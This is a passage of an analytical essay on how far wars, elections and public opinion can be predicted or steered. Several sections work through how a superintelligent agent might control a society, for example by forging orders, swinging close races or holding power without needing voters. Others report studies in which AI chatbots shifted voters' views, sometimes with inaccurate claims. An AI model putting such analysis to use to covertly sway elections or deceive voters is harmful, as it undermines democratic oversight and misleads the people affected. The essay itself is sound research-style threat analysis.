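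This result supports the view that an agent can do well without seeing far ahead, but it applies only to some agents. In the model, the decision-maker's actions do not affect the world she is adapting to. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits individuals and firms better than large organisations whose actions change their own surroundings. It would also be less suited to an agent trying to steer a country, because the agent's opponents would respond to what it did.

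The model also assumes that every mistake can be corrected, though with some loss. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to remember that "you can always adjust." A manufacturer usually can, but a general who has lost his army can't, and neither can a party on the day after an election. Millner and Heyen accept that someone who must decide once and then wait, as a farmer does after planting, needs a forecast that reaches as far as the result.

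### What it takes to steer a society

According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires sending in signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and doing so faster than the Lyapunov time. If chaos in a brain amplified the motion of atoms up to the level of behaviour, the controller would need to make atomic-scale corrections inside the skull. If the smallest disturbances averaged out at some level, such as whole neurons, the disturbances that mattered would come from the person's surroundings, and someone else might be able to control those.

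Both parts of this condition seem too strict. A thermostat can warm a room by turning on a heater, whatever cooled the room. Similarly, a magnet can move a pinball back by half a millimetre even if the error began with a few atoms. The controller only needs to measure and correct the error at some scale before it grows too large to reverse. As for speed, the Lyapunov time in the worked example is about 1.4 steps, yet the agent keeps control with readings eight steps old if nothing new disturbs the system.

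AI Impacts is probably right to conclude that nobody can completely control a human brain, but getting a person's vote or signature doesn't require controlling which neurons fire. Aims like these mainly require timely measurements, suitable means of influence, continued access and no strong rival pushing the other way.

Suppose a campaign takes three days to run a survey, four to decide on a response, and seven to make an advertisement and get people to see it. A superintelligence could cut the four days to a few minutes, but the whole process would still take ten days. If it had access to voters' messages, it could save more time by reading them instead of running a survey, but it could not make voters respond faster. In a 1955 essay, von Neumann observed that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, and that faster technology had therefore mainly spread processes over larger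 areas without shortening them much. Because people respond slowly, a fast agent has more chances to correct its course before opinion moves far, but it must also wait longer to learn whether a correction worked.

The agent's levers have to affect the thing that is going wrong, and affect it strongly enough. A central bank can slow the rise in prices by raising interest rates, but it can't replace a failed harvest. Greater intelligence would help an agent find levers that nobody had noticed and choose where a small action would have the most effect. It does not directly supply money, legal authority or soldiers, though it may help an agent obtain them or persuade people who have them.

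Feedback control also stops working soon after the agent loses access to the system. If the agent in the worked example has kept the deviation below 0.002 and someone disconnects it, the deviation can grow past 1 in nine steps. However, an agent doesn't always need lasting access. The imaginary party in the earlier example, whose support settles at either 20% or 60% of the vote, needs only one push past 40%, after which the voters' responses to one another raise its support to 60%. An agent may be able to stop intervening once it has moved a society from one stable state to another, but it has to keep intervening to hold a society in an unstable state.

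A rival can ruin control even if both sides measure perfectly. Suppose one agent wants the quantity in the worked example to be 0 and another wants it to be 1. At each step, both agents make the correction that would reach their own target exactly if the other did nothing. Starting from 0, the quantity goes to 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, swinging further and further from both targets.

An agent that could predict its rival's corrections could allow for them, so greater intelligence is an advantage. It might still not be enough against a rival that can push harder. If the agent can push the quantity by at most 0.1 per step and the rival can push it by 0.5, the rival can drive it away from 0 even if the agent knows every move in advance.

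## Wars and battles

War is hard to predict and control because each side tries to undo what the other does. How hard a war is to predict depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Whether a war will start, who will win a battle, who will win the war and how many people will die are separate questions, and a forecaster can answer one well and another badly.

In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials publicly warned that the invasion was coming. Many Western officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russia could not hide the army it had moved to the border, but officials could not judge from satellite images how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

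Vladimir Putin knew when the invasion of Ukraine would start because he ordered it, but he misjudged how the war would go. Adam Elkus, in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), attributes much of this error to how Putin planned the invasion. Putin worked largely in secret with a small group, informants and officers sent him the reports he wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict him. A cleverer leader who believed the same reports might have made the same mistake. Part of Putin's uncertainty was still reducible, because an independent way of checking the reports could have prevented some of the error.

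### Clausewitz on friction and chance

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, left his book *On War* unfinished when he died in 1831. He thought no theory could predict the course of a war in detail. One reason is that the enemy reacts. Another is what he called friction, the many small hitches that make an army fall short of its plans. Even the least important person in an army may cause a delay that nobody could have foreseen, and orders and reports become garbled as they pass through the ranks. He also thought that no other human activity depends so much on chance. He compared war to a game of cards, in which a player can calculate some of the odds but must also judge the other players.

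In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear. In a nonlinear system, a small cause may have a huge effect, and nobody can work out how the whole behaves by studying the parts separately and adding up the results.

Beyerchen relies mainly on an image from the first chapter of *On War*, which compares a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets. The magnets stand for the passions of the people, the chances that face the commander, and the policy of the government. A pendulum over one magnet soon comes to rest, but over three it darts about in a long path that nobody can repeat exactly. Beyerchen thinks Clausewitz understood that tiny causes can grow, so that no commander can calculate in advance "which nail on which shoe will turn out to be critical", but he does not claim that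 Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory.

Beyerchen's reading of Clausewitz is convincing, but it is weaker as evidence about war. He interprets a book and draws an analogy with physical systems, without measuring how fast errors grow in any real campaign. Nonlinear systems can also be easy to predict. One of his examples is Clausewitz's account of defeat, in which soldiers desert and abandon their weapons, morale sinks, and more soldiers then desert. The effect is out of proportion to the cause, but once the collapse is under way, an observer can be more confident about who will win. Even the pendulum is predictable from some starting points. If someone releases it gently, very close to one magnet, it will settle there, even if they measured its position only roughly.

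### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battle with a pair of equations in 1916. Suppose two forces of A and B fighters can all shoot at one another, and each fighter puts enemies out of action at a steady rate, a for the first force and b for the second. In each short stretch of time, the first force loses b × B fighters and the second loses a × A. It follows that the quantity

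a × A² − b × B²

stays the same throughout the battle, because both terms shrink at the same rate, 2abAB. This is Lanchester's square law.

If 1,000 fighters meet 800 who are equally effective, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. When the smaller force has nobody left, the larger one must still have 600 fighters, since 600² is 360,000, so it has lost 400. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets.

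The table shows how the result changes with the size of the smaller force. The last column shows how effective each fighter in that force would need to be, relative to an enemy fighter, for the battle to end in a draw.

| Smaller force, against 1,000 | Survivors in the larger force if all are equally effective | Effectiveness the smaller force needs for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 141 | 1.02 times |
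| 900 | 436 | 1.23 times |
| 800 | 600 | 1.56 times |
| 500 | 866 | 4 times |
| 250 | 968 | 16 times |
| 100 | 995 | 100 times |

When both sides are equally effective, the gap between them grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system. But the larger side stays larger, so a forecaster who knows which side is larger at the start can predict the winner. Small errors matter only when the forces are nearly equal. A forecaster who miscounts by 2% may predict the wrong winner when 1,000 fighters meet 990, but when 1,000 meet 800, she will be right even if the smaller force is 50% more effective per fighter than she thought.

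The values of a and b are hard to know. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, cite work on fundamental ambiguities in using and calibrating Lanchester's laws. The form of the law also depends on how people fight. If neither side can see its targets and both fire into an area, the sizes of the forces are no longer squared. A battle of 1,000 against 800 then leaves 200 survivors instead of 600, and a force half the size needs only twice the effectiveness to match the larger one.

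A list of weapons does not give the values either. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, the political scientist Stephen Biddle distinguishes theories that compare the two sides' technology, which led to the use of Lanchester's equations, from assessments of how armies use what they have. Those assessments depend on tactics, skill, morale and leadership. The forecasters who expected Kyiv to fall could count tanks much more easily than judge morale.

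### When more troops turn a win into a loss

Under the square law, extra troops always help. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), a study for the American research organisation RAND, showed that this can fail once commanders make decisions during the battle. In its simple computer model, each side could call for reinforcements depending on how the fighting was going. For many starting positions, giving one side more troops made its result worse.

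In a hypothetical battle, Blue has 1,000 fighters in the line and 300 in reserve, and all fighters on both sides are equally effective. The Blue commander compares the forces once, at the start, and adds the reserve to the line only if Red outnumbers the line by more than 10%. Otherwise, the reserve fights alone after the line has fallen.

| Red's force | Does Blue call the reserve at the start? | Result |
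|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | No | Red beats the line with 320 left, then the reserve with 112 left |
| 1,150 | Yes | Blue wins with 606 left |
| 1,400 | Yes | Red wins with 520 left |

Red wins with 1,050 troops and loses with 1,150, because the extra hundred alarm the Blue commander in time.

The RAND model has many more such thresholds. Both sides check the state of the battle at every step, reinforcements arrive in batches after a delay, and either side may withdraw. If Blue starts with 450 troops, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. If Blue starts with 900, Red wins whenever it starts with more than about 2,800 and loses otherwise. Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to mathematical chaos and found that larger, more complex models could have them too.

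These results come from a model, and they apply to war only as far as real commanders follow similar rules. The reversal in the invented battle disappears if Blue always calls the reserve at once, as a sensible officer who saw 1,050 enemies coming would probably do. But a milder version of the effect seems realistic. Governments often send help only when an attack looks serious, so an attacker may gain by keeping the attack small. This would make the defender's threshold for sending help worth knowing, but it would not make the battle chaotic.

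Real battles also differ in many small ways that a fixed model leaves out. If an analyst randomly varies the settings of the RAND model by a few per cent and runs each battle a thousand times, most of the reversals vanish, and Red's chance of winning rises fairly smoothly with its numbers. The analyst could then know the odds without being able to predict the winner. However, the smoothness depends partly on the analyst's choices. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the amount of randomness and where it is added to the model can matter a great deal.

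### Forecasting where people will fight

A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, so this is easy to forecast. To exclude such easy successes, the forecasting project VIEWS held a contest to predict changes in the number of deaths. Each team had to submit forecasts by September 2020 for the period from October 2020 to March 2021, for whole countries and for small squares on a map of Africa. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports that a scoring committee independent of the organisers and contestants took part.

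Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* that the models predicted changes in fighting better than a baseline did. The models' combined forecast was significantly better than the average individual forecast. Models that used the location and timing of past fighting did particularly well, even with little other information. But even sophisticated models predicted poorly when fighting suddenly intensified, eased or jumped to a distant region. The organisers think there is probably a limit on accuracy, though a contest among teams with much the same data cannot show where it is.

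Forecasts in the next contest had to be probabilities rather than single numbers. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives the example of a country where the average forecast is ten deaths next month but there is a small chance of a thousand, which an aid agency needs to know about. Teams from 13 research institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, with several months still to come, the organisers' own simple benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of all the contestants' more elaborate models for both countries and smaller areas. Conflictology projects each place's recent record forward.

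Some conflict forecasts hold up for years. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares predictions that Hegre and colleagues made in 2011 with what had happened by 2018, and judges them reasonably accurate. They were more accurate for major conflicts than for minor ones, and they missed some important region-wide changes. So a forecaster can identify years ahead which countries are at risk without knowing when that pattern will change.

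Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann assessed conflict prediction in an essay in *Science* in 2017. According to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, they think prediction is possible only within a very limited scope, because world history is so complex and the data are few and poor. The results from VIEWS fit this view, but an agent that could read ministers' messages and follow every army lorry would have much more data.

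Whether a war starts is also the question that one person can most easily decide. A president who commands an army can start a war on a date he chooses, and an agent that had his trust or could forge his orders might be able to do the same. Preventing a war is harder because any of several governments may start it.

### How many people will die

Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, also looked for patterns in the sizes and dates of wars. Clauset studied the same question with modern statistics in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using records of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. He presents the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

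The median of these wars killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million. Clauset found that the sizes of the larger wars fit a power law. By his figures, when the size threshold rises tenfold, the number of wars above it falls by a factor of only about 3.4. The average size of past wars is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next one, because a single huge war can change that average greatly.

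The start dates of past wars fit a process in which new wars begin at random, on average one every 1.91 years. If that is right, the time since the last war doesn't help predict the next. Nobody could predict the year of a great war long in advance, but the probability of one might be fairly steady. Under this model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years is 43%, or between 5% and 6% per decade.

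The historical record does not settle whether large wars have become less likely since 1945, as many people believe. Ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1914 and 1939, and only five began between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the odds of such wars never change, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the later one. He calculated that the recent pattern would have to continue for about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. The record so far rules out a dramatic change in the odds but not a moderate one.

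The University of Colorado Boulder quotes Clauset as saying that human agency plays "a critical role" in particular wars, but that the international system moderates how much individuals or coalitions can change the longer-term pattern. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the leaders in the record were human. Clauset's test would also probably have missed it if one of them had moderately changed the odds of war for fifty years.

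A war's eventual death toll stays uncertain even after the fighting has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared the battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the year before, for wars from 1946 to 2008. It found that large wars usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year brings a 10% risk that the fighting will become about twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it will become at least ten times as deadly. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such doubling in five further years is 41%, and the chance of at least one tenfold rise is 5%.

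Clauset and colleagues found that fighting was about as likely to intensify as to ease, though it might be expected to ease as each side learns how strong the other is. The exception was very large civil wars, which tended to become less deadly. The study found no such tendency in large wars between states.

In simulations of civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most death tolls were between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Such a wide range would be of little use to a government deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

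The errors multiply from year to year, as they do in a chaotic system, but here they come from noise, because the simulation draws each year's change at random. A real escalation has causes that someone may know about. In Afghanistan, about 30,000 people a year died while the Soviet Union supported the government and the United States armed the rebels. After Soviet forces withdrew, the figure fell to around 5,000. A forecaster who knew of the Soviet plans could have expected the death toll to change, and perhaps in which direction. The thousandfold range therefore applies to someone who knows little about the particular war, and the prediction ceiling may be much higher.

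### What a large technical lead changes

Wars between evenly matched sides are unpredictable, but that does not protect a side that is far behind. Under the square law, a force half the size of its enemy needs four times the individual effectiveness to draw. Suppose 500 fighters with new weapons are each 16 times as effective as the 1,000 who oppose them. They win with 433 left. If bad weather, broken equipment and garbled orders halve their effectiveness, they still win, with 354 left. Such friction would have to cut their effectiveness by three quarters to put the result in doubt. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about how effective the new weapons are and still predict the winner.

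Some battles have been won quickly. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad about three weeks after invading Iraq.

After the United States defeated Iraq's army in 2003, insurgents fought the Americans there for years. The United States also had far greater firepower than its enemies in Vietnam, but it withdrew in 1973 and North Vietnam won the war two years later. The Taliban lost Kabul within weeks of the American attack in 2001 and retook it in 2021. In each case, a forecaster who looked only at weapons would have predicted the open battles well but not what came after.

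The square law assumes that both sides stay in sight and shoot until one of them has nobody left. Guerrillas hide, choose when to fight and recruit replacements for those they lose. They may get help from abroad, as the Afghan rebels did against the Soviet army. Analysts have adapted Lanchester's equations to guerrilla warfare, but no equation for a battle shows how long a government will think a war worth fighting. Clausewitz held that fighting changes what each side wants from the war, and that a defeat may rouse the losers to greater efforts.

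These famous defeats show that a technical lead makes a war predictable only if the stronger side can get what it wants by winning battles. It can sink a fleet or seize a port that way, but governing a hostile population also requires watching and controlling it for as long as the hostility lasts. The defeats do not show how often the stronger side loses, because people remember them partly for being surprising.

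The stronger sides in these wars also chose to leave while they still had the means to fight, because their governments or voters had lost patience. An agent that worked through a human government would face the same limit, unlike one that did not depend on voters, soldiers or taxpayers.

### AI in planning and command

Better command can win a battle without better weapons. Under Lanchester's square law, two equal forces of 1,000 destroy each other. But if one commander catches the enemy in two separate halves, she beats the first 500 with 866 of her own fighters left, and the second with 707 left. She has to know where the halves are and strike before they join up. An AI system that processed reports from thousands of sensors and planned in seconds could help with both. It would need to predict only a few hours ahead, but it could not make its side's lorries move any faster.

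Such a system might also learn its opponent's habits. In the invented battle, an observer who knows only the numbers would find Blue's results erratic, but a Red commander who had worked out the 10% rule would attack with 1,050 troops instead of 1,150. Blue could counter this by sometimes calling the reserve at random.

Elkus doubts that intelligence would matter so much. He complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans run into friction, while the machine gets people to do whatever it needs. A real system would depend on helpers who lied to it, cheated it, misunderstood it or acted against their own interests. Much of its data would be false, and its opponents would have AI systems too. He admits that none of this decisively refutes the stories.

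His argument shows that an intelligent planner still needs reliable reports and willing helpers, but not that greater intelligence would bring little advantage in getting them. Putin's informants could deceive him partly because he had cut himself off from other sources. An AI system could check each informant's claims against intercepted calls, satellite pictures and other informants' reports. It might also replace some unreliable helpers with drones, which do not desert or flatter. Drones have their own friction, such as jammed signals and faulty software, and one fault can stop every machine of the same type at once.

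Measuring whether an AI system speeds up military planning is much easier than measuring whether it improves the plans. Officers can replay a war game hundreds of times, but the score shows only how well a plan works under the game's rules. In the erratic part of the RAND model, a system that tried thousands of plans might find that Red wins with one particular number of troops and loses with slightly more or fewer. That plan would be useless on a real battlefield, where nobody can count either force so exactly. The system's developers would do better to vary the settings and choose a plan that usually wins.

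Small decisions that come up every day are easier to test. An army can check whether an AI system picks safer routes for its convoys, or whether the vehicles it labels as enemy tanks are enemy tanks. After a few months the army may have thousands of results to compare with those of human officers. But a good record with convoys is weak evidence about whether the same system should advise a government on going to war. Few governments face that decision often enough to provide a fair test.

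Faster decisions can also make matters worse. If both sides automate their responses, the exchange may swing out of control, as it does between two agents with different targets, before a person has looked at it. Pausing for human review would slow the exchange, but a side that paused alone would risk losing the battle.

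## Elections and voting

Elections are easier to forecast than wars in two ways. Everyone knows the date, and pollsters can ask voters how they plan to vote. Each side's share of the vote is therefore fairly predictable, but the winner often isn't, because in most elections the side with more votes takes everything. When the sides are nearly level, a forecaster who is wrong about the shares by a fraction of a point can still name the wrong winner.

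Political scientists have long forecast American presidential elections from "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the record of the party in power. They publish these forecasts weeks or months before the vote. Newer forecasters, including 538, rely mainly on polls and update their figures until the last day. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compared the two methods' errors in predicting a party's share of the two-party vote. The table gives these errors in percentage points. Its last column gives the error of always predicting 50%, calculated from the official results.

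| Election | Average forecast from fundamentals | 538's last forecast | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3.4 | – | 3.5 |
| 1996 | 1.4 | – | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 5.0 | – | 0.3 |
| 2004 | 2.9 | – | 1.2 |
| 2008 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2012 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Over all eight elections, the fundamentals missed by 2.1 points on average and the baseline by 2.3, so presidential vote shares are easy to predict to within a few points mainly because they are never far from 50%. From 2008 to 2020 the forecasters did clearly better than the baseline. The fundamentals missed by 1.0 point on average and three poll-based forecasters by 0.9, although the polls contain far more data. Each figure for the fundamentals is an average of 6 to 16 forecasts, whose errors partly cancel, so a single forecast would usually have missed by more.

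An error of one point in a party's vote share is an error of two points in the margin between the two sides. Hillary Clinton won the national vote by about two points in 2016 but lost the presidency because Donald Trump won the Electoral College. Two poll-based sites, 538 and the Princeton Election Consortium, missed the vote share that year by almost the same amount, 0.8 and 0.9 points. But on the morning of the election, 538 gave Clinton a 72% chance of winning and Princeton gave her 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). The New York Times gave her 91% and The Huffington Post 98%.

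Forecasters can agree about the votes and disagree about the winner because the chance of winning also depends on how wrong the polls might be. A candidate with a three-point lead has a 73% chance of winning if the typical error in the margin is 5 points, and a 99% chance if it is 1.3 points. Sam Wang, who co-founded the Princeton site, said afterwards that state polls had never failed in this way in a presidential election before. 538 had allowed more room for such a failure. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that forecasts of this kind lower turnout, so an overconfident forecast may also affect the result.

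Voters may also change their minds between the forecast and the election. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) that the polls moved by about 3 points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and by about 9 in 1976. Such large shifts are probably less likely now that more Americans vote for the same party every time. But loyal voters on both sides keep elections close, so the winner may be no easier to predict.

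Even the candidates can change after a forecast is made. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, academic forecasters had to submit their articles for a special issue by 17 July 2024. Their models assumed that a sitting president was running, but Joe Biden withdrew four days after the deadline.

### How long it takes to rank the forecasters

When Grimmer and colleagues wrote, 538 had named the right winner in three presidential elections out of four. They calculated that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would need six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 559.

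Two good forecasters are much harder to tell apart. If the favourite really has an 89% chance of winning each election, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to be 95% sure of outscoring a rival who always says 85%.

Fifty states vote at once, which might seem to give fifty tests of a forecaster in each election. But polls that underestimate a candidate in Ohio tend to underestimate him in Michigan too. The formula that Grimmer and colleagues derive implies that if the errors in any two states have a correlation of ρ, then N states are worth only

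N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding every county in the country would not raise it above 3.3.

In a simulation where 538's 2020 model was exactly right, it took 84 years of state results to show that The Economist's forecast was worse. It took 56 years to show the same for 538's own 2016 forecast, which was four years out of date.

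These figures depend on judging forecasters by the winners they pick and the probabilities they assign. Comparing predicted and actual vote shares provides more information, since a forecaster who misses by five percentage points has done worse than one who misses by half a point. But four elections are too few to distinguish an average error of 1.0 points from one of 0.9.

A superintelligence that forecast presidential elections slightly better than the best existing forecaster could not prove it from those elections alone within anyone's lifetime, because they happen only every four years. The same record is also too short to show that existing forecasters are already close to being as accurate as possible. An AI system could measure its skill much sooner on races for Congress and state offices, though Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill in other races is good evidence of skill in presidential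 ones.

### Florida in 2000

George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million, and winning the state made him president. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues) estimates that his opponent, Al Gore, lost more than 2,000 votes because of the ballot design in one county, Palm Beach.

The "butterfly" ballot listed the candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Gore was listed second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, who was listed first on the right-hand page. Buchanan got 3,407 votes in Palm Beach County, a number that *A statistical assessment of Buchanan's vote in Palm Beach County* (Smith, 2002) calls unexpectedly large.

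Wand and colleagues checked whether something other than the butterfly ballot could explain Buchanan's votes in Palm Beach County. Of the 3,053 American counties where he was a candidate, Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of votes for him. His share there was also four times as high on election-day ballots as on postal ones, which did not use the butterfly design. The postal comparison is especially convincing because a hidden group of Buchanan supporters in the county should have raised his share of the postal votes too.

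The lost votes mattered so much because Florida gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first and the rest of the country had split almost evenly, not because their effect multiplied as errors do in a chaotic system. A forecaster who had seen the ballot and tested it on a few hundred people could have predicted roughly how many votes Gore would lose, but she could not have known that so few would decide the election.

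### When a small change of opinion moves policy a long way

In a close election, a few votes can change who wins. The effect on policy depends on how far apart the possible winners' positions are. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2018), in *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections*, call an election unstable if an arbitrarily small change in voters' opinions can greatly change the outcome. Many earlier models assumed that each further step between a candidate's position and a voter's bothers the voter at least as much as the last. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam drop this assumption, so voters in their model can lose interest in candidates whose positions are far from their own.

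In an invented example, political positions run from 0 to 10, and the position with the most support wins. All voters support a candidate who shares their exact position. Support falls to 88% among voters one step away from the candidate, 61% at two steps, 32% at three and 1% at six.

If half the voters are at 4 on a left-right scale and half are at 6, a candidate at 5 has the support of 88% of them. A candidate at 4 or 6 has the support of only about 81%, so the candidate at 5 wins. If a few voters then move from 4 to 6, the winning position moves very slightly to the right.

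If the two halves are at 2 and 8 instead, a candidate at 5 has only 32% support, while a candidate at 2 or 8 has about 51%. If 50.1% of the voters are at 2, the winner will be close to 2, but if two voters in every thousand then move to 8, the winner will be close to 8.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also prove that every unstable election contains "negatively represented" opinions, meaning that a shift in these opinions shifts the outcome in the opposite direction. Suppose 50.1% of the voters are at 2, and one voter in a hundred moves further left, from 2 to 0. Some of those who moved no longer support the candidate at 2, who therefore loses to the candidate at 8, and policy moves to the right. *How Democracies Polarize* (2022) describes another way this can happen, in which a party's voters move away from the centre and choose a nominee whom fewer other people will vote for.

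It is hard to tell whether a real election is unstable, because nobody can rerun it. *How Democracies Polarize* explains that researchers can only infer instability from results that swing much further than opinions plausibly could have.

An unstable election may be no harder to forecast than any other close one, but there is more to gain from influencing it, because a push that would move policy from 5 to just above 5 in a stable election moves it from 2 to 8 in an unstable one.

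### What a one-point shift buys

Suppose the actual margin follows a bell curve around the forecast margin with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two results in three fall within 3 points of the forecast. The table shows a side's chance of winning if someone shifts the margin in its favour.

| Expected margin before the shift | No shift | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 3 points | Shift of 6 points |
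|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 points behind | 16% | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 6 points behind | 2.3% | 4.8% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 points behind | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A one-point shift adds 13 percentage points to a side's chance of winning a tied race, but only 2.5 if that side is six points behind. So a little influence matters most in close races, where the winner is also hardest to predict.

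Better forecasts would make the same influence more effective. Suppose ten Senate races all look tied, their results are independent, and an agent can shift the margin by one point in only one of them. If it picks a race at random, it has a 13% chance of changing the winner. If it knew all ten final margins beforehand, it could pick a race that its side would otherwise lose by less than a point, and there is a 75% chance that at least one such race exists. Perfect foresight would make the agent nearly six times as likely to gain a seat. However, an agent that could shift the margin by one point in all ten races would gain 1.3 seats on average without any foresight.

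Bush was very lucky to benefit from the butterfly ballot, which moved Florida's margin by about 0.03 points. By the same arithmetic, a shift of that size would change the winner about once in 220 elections that looked tied beforehand and had the same spread of possible results, so a plan to swing an election this way would almost certainly fail.

### How far people can be persuaded

Campaigns try to shift margins partly by persuading voters, but most careful tests have found that this hardly works. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will visit, call or write to, and later compare them with voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 such experiments and added nine new ones, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. In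 both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

Some campaigning does change minds. Mother Jones reports that in Kalla and Broockman's data, persuasion had an effect a few months before an election, but the effect wore off by election day. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a more lasting exception. Working America, a canvassing group with links to trade unions, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. With this kind of feedback control, Working America didn't have to predict beforehand who would be open to persuasion.

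Conversations with AI models have had larger effects, at least in the short run. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each of which argued for a set position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

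The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give plenty of facts and evidence. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The models changed people's opinions even though they had no emulation of anyone to practise on and barely benefited from knowing who they were talking to. This weakens AI Impacts' suggestion that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate. However, under the most persuasive conditions, 30% of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

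Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether talking to an AI model changed people's support for candidates, rather than their opinions on issues. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants and took place about two months before the 2024 election. The model that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (*Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing candidate moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump.

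David Rand, a senior researcher on both 2025 studies, said in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one person in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their answer about whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. He said about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade better than skilled people. AI models and several groups of people argued for the same positions in text conversations with strangers. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, and how much further the AI models moved them.

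| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI's average. The best of them moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI, so even the best human persuaders fell short of what is possible in such conversations.

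The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote almost 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. If this explanation is right, the advantage came more from speed and volume than from deep insight into the people being persuaded.

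The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a test with money, people who could donate part of a £1 bonus gave about 21 pence more to Save the Children after talking to an AI model than after a neutral chat, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

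### When nobody pays voters to listen

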